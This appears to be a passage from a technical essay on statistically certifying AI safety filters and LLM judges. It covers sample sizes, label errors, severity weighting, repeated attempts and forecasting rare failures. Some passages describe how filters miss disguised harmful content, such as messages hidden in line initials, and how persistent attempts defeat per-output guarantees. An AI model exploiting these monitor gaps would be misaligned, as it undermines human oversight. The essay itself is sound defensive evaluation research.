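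Random sampling wastes labels when harmful outputs are rare, so a team may prefer to sample suspicious outputs for labeling at a higher rate. It must then weight each error by the inverse of that output's selection probability, so a miss with a one-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 misses. The binomial calculation no longer applies to these weighted losses, and a few large weights can make the bound very wide.

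Anglin recommends dividing data at the highest level of grouping, so that no person's texts appear in both the training and the test set. For a filter, this means keeping all variants of a template, or all turns of a conversation, in the same set. The team can then compare the miss rate on templates that the developers used with the miss rate on templates they never saw. If the second rate is clearly higher, a test that mixes the two will understate the miss rate on new requests.

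The team can split its traffic by date, developing the filter on older traffic and testing it on newer traffic, to see how much the error rate changed over a real interval. It can also look for a shift without labels by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, then testing it on equal numbers of fresh examples of each. No classifier's accuracy on this test can exceed (1 + d)/2, where d is the total-variation distance between old and new outputs, so an accuracy of 55% means that d is at least about 0.10. An accuracy near 50% does not show that d is small, since a better classifier might find a difference.

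A certificate should expire when the monitored model, its system prompt or the user base changes, and after a fixed period even if none of them changes. If the team issues a separate 95% certificate every month for a year, the chance that at least one of the twelve is false can be as high as 46% with independent samples. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence in all twelve certificates, the team needs a monthly test of 546 harmful outputs with no misses, instead of 299.

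Drawing these outputs at random from live traffic throughout the month also makes it harder for attackers to wait for the test to end. If they can't tell which outputs the evaluator will label, any successful attack may end up in the next test. The team will still learn of the attack only after the harmful output has reached a user.

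## Whether 0-1 loss counts the errors that matter

Even when test items are drawn independently from deployment, a certificate bounds only what the loss measures. The 0-1 loss treats every label as correct and every wrong decision as equally bad, so a missed insult counts as much as a missed weapons recipe. It also scores one output at a time, although some users will repeat a request hundreds of times. An evaluator can correct for each of these problems, but usually needs more items or better labels to do so.

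### High accuracy with most harmful outputs missed

If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 299 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the filter makes no errors on it. The team could then correctly certify an error rate below 1%, even though the filter misses every harmful output.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 responses that four language models gave to Chinese prompts disguising harmful requests. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been right about 80% of the time.

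| Filter | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| NeMo Guard | 80.7% | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 76.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 36.5% | 12.4% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 have the same accuracy, but their miss rates are 20 percentage points apart.

A limit on the overall error rate also limits the miss rate. If a share p of outputs is harmful and the overall error rate is at most ε, the miss rate is at most ε/p. When p is 0.1%, certifying a miss rate of at most 1% this way requires an overall error rate of at most 0.001%. To certify that, the classifier must label about 300,000 random outputs with no misses or false alarms.

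Certifying each error rate on its own class is better. If the team fixes a 1% limit for both rates in advance and publishes only if the filter passes both tests, 299 harmful and 299 harmless items without errors are enough for 95% confidence in the combined claim, because a filter that exceeds either limit passes the corresponding test at most 5% of the time. If the team instead reports whatever upper bounds it calculates from the data, it needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence that both hold. Certifying a 1% limit then takes 368 items of each kind without errors.

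The two rates also stay the same when harmful outputs become rarer, provided that the outputs within each class don't change. Precision does not. In Yang and colleagues' test, 65% of the responses that WildGuard flagged were unsafe. If only one response in 1,000 were unsafe, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give a precision below 1%. (Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since every prompt in the test was risky.)

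### Finding rare harmful outputs

When only one in 1,000 outputs is harmful, finding 299 harmful ones by random sampling requires labelling about 299,000 outputs. Stratified sampling reduces this number by dividing the traffic into groups and labelling more outputs from the groups where harm is more common. Suppose a screening model puts 1% of traffic into a high-risk group that contains 90% of all harmful outputs. Then 9% of that group is harmful, and labelling about 3,300 outputs from it would find 299 harmful ones.

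However, finding no misses in the high-risk sample certifies a miss rate of at most 1% only for that group. The other 99% of traffic contains the remaining tenth of the harmful outputs. If the filter misses all of those, its overall miss rate is at least 10%. To rule out an overall miss rate above 1%, the team would have to show that fewer than one in 99,000 outputs in the low-risk group is a missed harmful one, even if the filter caught every harmful output in the high-risk group. That takes about 297,000 labels, so the saving disappears.

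Stratification therefore saves labels only if the team assumes either that the screening model overlooks very few harmful outputs or that the filter catches the overlooked ones as reliably as the rest. The second assumption is doubtful if the screening model and the filter are both language models trained on similar data.

A team can also make the monitored model produce harmful outputs more often and correct for this with weights. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift a model's internal activations so that it refuses less, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of how often the original model would produce harm in response to a given prompt.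 The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 0.01%.

The method requires the unsafe version to give a positive probability to every output the original could produce. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. That makes the estimate unbiased, but a certificate also needs a limit on the weights. If the original model has a 10% share at each token, the weight of a 100-token output could in principle reach 10¹⁰⁰. Drawing a tenth of all outputs entirely from the original model instead would cap the weights at 10. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply, but would require 100 times as many samples as for losses between 0 and 1.

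### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification treats the two errors differently by choosing the safety filter with the lowest false-alarm rate among those whose miss rate is at most α. If the team knew the distributions of harmful and harmless outputs, the best filter would block an output whenever it was sufficiently more probable among harmful outputs than among harmless ones.

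In practice, the team trains a score and sets the threshold on held-out harmful outputs. The umbrella algorithm (Tong and colleagues, 2018) chooses this threshold using exact binomial probabilities. It is essentially the upper-confidence-bound calibration described earlier and needs the same number of harmful outputs.

Rademacher complexity appears in the theory of training such classifiers. Han, Chen and Sun applied it in a 2009 paper cited by *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020). Zhang, Tian and Li used it in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), where some training labels are wrong. They prove that their classifier's error rate on the protected class exceeds α by at most an amount on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of training items. The proof requires the Rademacher complexity of the class of fitted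 probability models to shrink at that rate, which it does if the parameters are bounded and the features have finite variance.

The theorem doesn't give a sample size, because it leaves the constant unspecified. With 10,000 items, the excess would be 0.1 percentage points if the constant were 0.1, and 10 points if it were 10. Zhang, Tian and Li acknowledge that the umbrella algorithm offers a stricter guarantee, since it keeps the true error rate below α with high probability.

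Zhang, Tian and Li also show that the rate of labelling errors can't be determined from noisy labels alone, because different combinations of true class distributions and labelling errors can produce the same data. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that the log of the ratio between the class distributions is linear in chosen features, and that labelling errors depend only on an output's true class. They get good results in simulations and on real data under these assumptions, but a team that wants a certificate that doesn't depend on them has to obtain some correct labels.

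### Wrong labels

Suppose a test set contains 3,000 outputs labelled harmful, but 60 of them (2%) are actually harmless and the filter correctly passes them. If the filter misses 0.1% of the other 2,940, the team counts about 63 misses. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 2.6%, about 26 times the true miss rate. A larger test set with the same share of wrong labels would only bring the bound closer to 2.1%.

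Labelling harmless outputs as harmful makes a good filter look bad. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) found a related effect in training. Neyman–Pearson classifiers that ignore label noise keep the protected error rate below its limit, but they are too cautious and make many more errors of the other kind. For a filter, these mislabelled outputs have low scores, so the threshold must be lowered to keep apparent misses within the limit.

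Experts can remove most of the problem with little work by rechecking only the 63 apparent misses, mixed with some blocked outputs so that they can't tell which ones the filter blocked. If they identify the 60 wrong labels, three misses on 2,940 outputs remain and the bound falls to 0.26%.

The opposite error can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the filter misses 60 of 3,000 truly harmful outputs, and the labeller marks 55 of them as harmless. Those 55 drop out of the harmful sample, which leaves five misses in 2,945 outputs. The team then certifies a miss rate of at most 0.36%, although the true rate is 2%. This can easily happen if the labeller is a language model that fails to detect the same disguised content as the filter. To detect the error, experts have to check outputs that both the labeller and the filter classified as harmless.

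In public datasets, far more than 2% of labels are disputed. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and agreed with 72.5% of the original labels. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which are written to hide their purpose, than among the others (18.7% compared with 7.0%).

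*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that most of its filter's apparent misses on prompt benchmarks were mislabelled items. That may be true, but the developers were reviewing their own filter's failures. Checking only the failures can lower the measured miss rate but can't raise it, because it leaves out the items on which the filter agrees with a wrong label.

### How reliable LLM judges are

An LLM judge is a language model that labels outputs in place of a person. Some recent judges agree closely with people. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a judge that compared responses with a description of the expected unsafe answer agreed with one human annotator on 95% of 100 examples and with another on 96%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 97%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between a judge and a human on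 whether 185 responses complied unsafely. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

Even 95% agreement is low for certification. With five disagreements on 100 examples, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10% at 95% confidence, which is ten times a 1% limit on misses.

Other judges do worse, and they err in different directions. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a judge differed from human hate-speech labels on 13.6% of items, most often by calling harmless text hateful. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant responses. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false flags reached about 20 to 1, and showing it a few examples reduced the ratio to about 5 to 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm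 Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Disguised content is especially hard to detect. When unsafe responses hid a harmful message in the first characters of successive lines, none of the seven classifiers Yang and colleagues tested caught more than 27% of them, and the worst caught about 1%.

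*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses obtained by attacking open models, and found that the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above chance. The humans labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contains many more difficult cases than usual. The sample is more informative about StrongREJECT itself. By the paper's counts, the humans considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

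### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the measured rate. Suppose it wants to know the share θ of harmful outputs among those that passed the filter. The judge flags a share s of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears a share c of harmless ones (its specificity). The share it flags overall is then

q = θ · s + (1 − θ) · (1 − c),

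and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate,

θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the judge flags 5% of outputs if none are harmful and 5.85% if 1% are. The team has to detect this 0.85-point difference, and an error in its estimate of the specificity can hide it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about s and c. In one of their examples, an interval shorter than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled items, even with unlimited judge labels. An interval of one percentage point would require roughly 100 times as many. They also show how to divide the human labels between correct and incorrect responses to shorten the interval.

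In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a certification test. It estimates the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, applies the judge to a large set, and certifies only if the share flagged is far enough below what would be expected if the failure rate were at the limit. The required gap grows with the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With a 25% limit on the failure rate, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, they found that the test is more powerful than one using human labels alone if the judge is good enough.

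But at a limit of 1%, by their formula, a team using the judge in the example above needs about 1,700 human-labelled harmless outputs to have an even chance of certifying a filter that lets no harm through. A direct test needs only 299 human labels, and such a filter always passes it. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would have the same chance with about 2,100 judge labels and no human labels. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap".

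The estimates also have to come from outputs of the model being evaluated. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s + c − 1 for one judge on biology answers by two language models and got 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this number, so reusing one model's calibration for another can give a badly wrong result, and in Fiedler's case study a comparison gave the wrong direction with high confidence.

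The harmful outputs that matter for a filter are the ones it missed, and these will probably also be harder than average for a judge to recognize. If 1% of the outputs the filter passes are harmful, finding 100 harmful ones to measure the judge's sensitivity takes about 10,000 human labels.

### When experts disagree about the label

Correcting labels assumes that a right answer exists. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied a case in which experts often disagree. Before removing a gallbladder, surgeons should expose the anatomy clearly enough to avoid cutting the bile duct. An automated check analyzes the video and either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to look again. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and the majority decided the label. In 135 (27%) of the 495 training videos labeled insufficient, one of the three experts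 rated the view sufficient.

Xiang and colleagues first calibrated the check in the usual way, to confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On the test set, it wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed videos (21%). They prove that a more accurate model can make this worse. A model that predicted exactly what share of the expert pool would approve each video would rank the disputed videos just below the sufficient ones. If its threshold were lowered to confirm more sufficient videos, most of its permitted errors would be on disputed ones.

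The paper's alternative requires the 10% limit to hold separately for disputed videos and several other groups. It uses learn-then-test to choose a threshold that meets all the limits with 90% confidence. The new threshold wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, but the share of sufficient videos confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. The test was too small to verify the limit independently, since the 95% upper bound on the error rate after two errors is 15%. With 39 videos, the bound would have been below 10% only if there were zero errors.

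A safety team can protect disputed outputs in the same way. Each protected group needs enough calibration items to pass the binomial test on its own. That means 22 items for Xiang and colleagues' 10% limit at 90% confidence, and 299 for a 1% limit at 95%. If 27% of harmful outputs are disputed, the team needs about 1,100 harmful outputs to get 299 disputed ones.

Many benchmarks leave disputed items out. Yang and colleagues dropped 465 disputed responses from their test of classifiers on disguised requests and kept about 7,000 unsafe ones. If all 465 were harmful, a filter that missed only those would have a miss rate of about 6%, but its measured miss rate on the benchmark would be zero.

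### Severity

A miss rate counts severe and mild failures equally. Across the models Yang and colleagues tested, illegal activities had the lowest share of unsafe responses of any category, 18.3%, but the highest share of responses that were both unsafe and practically usable, 13.3%. For violence and terrorism, the shares were 20.9% and 7.7%.

A team can replace 0-1 loss with a loss that depends on severity. The Rademacher theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, and *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) applies it to losses between 0 and a maximum M. Dividing every loss by M, applying the theorem and multiplying back gives

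true average loss ≤ observed average loss + 2R + 3M · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where R is now the complexity of the severity-weighted losses. For a fixed filter R is still 0, so only the range of the loss adds to the cost.

Suppose an ordinary miss counts 1 and a severe one 100, and 1% of harmful outputs are severe. Without a filter, the average harm per harmful output is 1.99. The team wants to certify that the filter reduces this to at most 1% of its original value, or 0.0199. If it tests one random sample of harmful outputs and allows for every miss being severe, it needs about 15,000 outputs without a miss. Testing severe and ordinary outputs separately requires only 598. If the filter misses none of 299 outputs in each group, the team can certify a miss rate of at most 1% in both, and the harm is then at most 1% of its original value whatever share of harmful outputs is severe. However,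 finding 299 severe outputs by random sampling would take about 29,900 harmful ones.

When the filter comes from a trained class, the contraction lemma, also called Talagrand's lemma, relates the complexity of the losses to that of the scores. Suppose the loss on each item changes by at most L when the score changes by 1. Then

R(losses) ≤ L · R(scores).

The proof replaces the loss with L times the score, one item at a time. It holds all the other random signs fixed and averages over the two signs of the chosen item. The best member of the class is some function f when that sign is plus and some function g when it is minus, so the item contributes the difference between their losses, which is at most L times the difference between their scores. The replacement therefore can't reduce the average, and repeating it for every item gives the lemma. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance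 Reweighting* (2014) uses the lemma to bound losses reweighted to correct for wrong labels.

The lemma doesn't apply directly to 0-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the earlier bound for a linear probe used a sloping loss with L equal to 1/γ. If severities range up to 100, L becomes 100/γ. A version of the lemma that allows a different L for each item gives a tighter bound, because the complexity term then grows with the root mean square of the severities, about 10 in this example, rather than their maximum. For the probe with 100,000 training items, the complexity term is 0.64. As in the earlier bound for the probe, the sampling term doesn't need the factor of 3, so it is M · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ), or 0.39 at 95% confidence. The total slack is about 1.0, roughly half the average harm of 1.99 without any filter.

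These bounds fail if harm has no maximum. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs, and one miss in 1,000 causes a million times as much harm as the others. If an ordinary miss counts as 1 unit of harm, the average per harmful output is about 10. A test of 3,000 harmful outputs has a 97% chance of containing no extreme miss, and the observed average is then about 0.01, a thousandth of the true value. No number of items gives a bound, because an event could always be too rare to appear in the test and harmful enough to dominate the average. The proof of the Rademacher theorem fails at its first step, since replacing one item can change the average by any amount. The team can cap the loss at some M, but the certificate then covers only harm up to the cap.

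### Repeated attempts

A filter with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 1,000 independent harmful outputs. A limit on the miss rate per output is therefore of little use to a developer worried about one determined user. The table assumes independent attempts. Its last column shows how many harmful outputs the filter must catch without a miss to give 95% confidence that at most 1% of the units in each row contain a miss.

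| Unit | Harmful outputs in each | Chance of a miss if the rate per output is 0.1% | Outputs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.1% | 299 |
| Conversation | 20 | 2.0% | 5,962 |
| Determined user | 1,000 | 63% | 298,073 |

The team could instead test 299 simulated users with 1,000 attempts each. This takes about the same number of outputs but remains valid when one user's attempts are related, as long as the users are independent of each other and typical of deployment.

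Two filters with the same miss rate per output can give a persistent user very different chances of success, depending on whether the results of repeated attempts are related. If a filter always misses the outputs of one request in 1,000 and catches all others, a user who repeats a single randomly chosen request succeeds with probability 0.1%, however often they try. If every request instead has an independent 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, the user has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

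Published studies often report results per attempt. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifier systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. This rate doesn't measure the share of skilled, persistent users who would find one.

Angell and colleagues measured how repeated sampling affects models without an external filter. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each request, a judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

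Some of this increase could come from the judge. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed a sample of responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and most were harmless. That sample came from adversarial attacks, so its error rate may not apply to plain requests. Still, a team that counts rare failures over many sampled responses should have people check the flagged ones.

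### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A certificate from a clean test can't go much below 3/n. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rarer failures by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has produced only safe answers, because the model's token probabilities give the chance of a particular harmful answer.

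A deployment with n queries has several kinds of risk. Each query i has an elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that the model's answer to it is a failure. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the aggregate risk is 63%, but the worst-query risk is only 0.01%. If one query has a probability of 63% and the rest have 0, both risks are 63%, and the developer can fix the problem by finding that query.

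The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest transformed values to the logarithm of how rare such values are. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst-query risk will be about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

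Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the transformed values, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

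These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a query's harm probability by several orders of magnitude, so the test has to include the range of wordings people will use. The forecasts also have no stated confidence level. A developer can use them to decide which failures to look for before release, but a predicted worst-query risk of 0.1% could easily turn out to be 1%.
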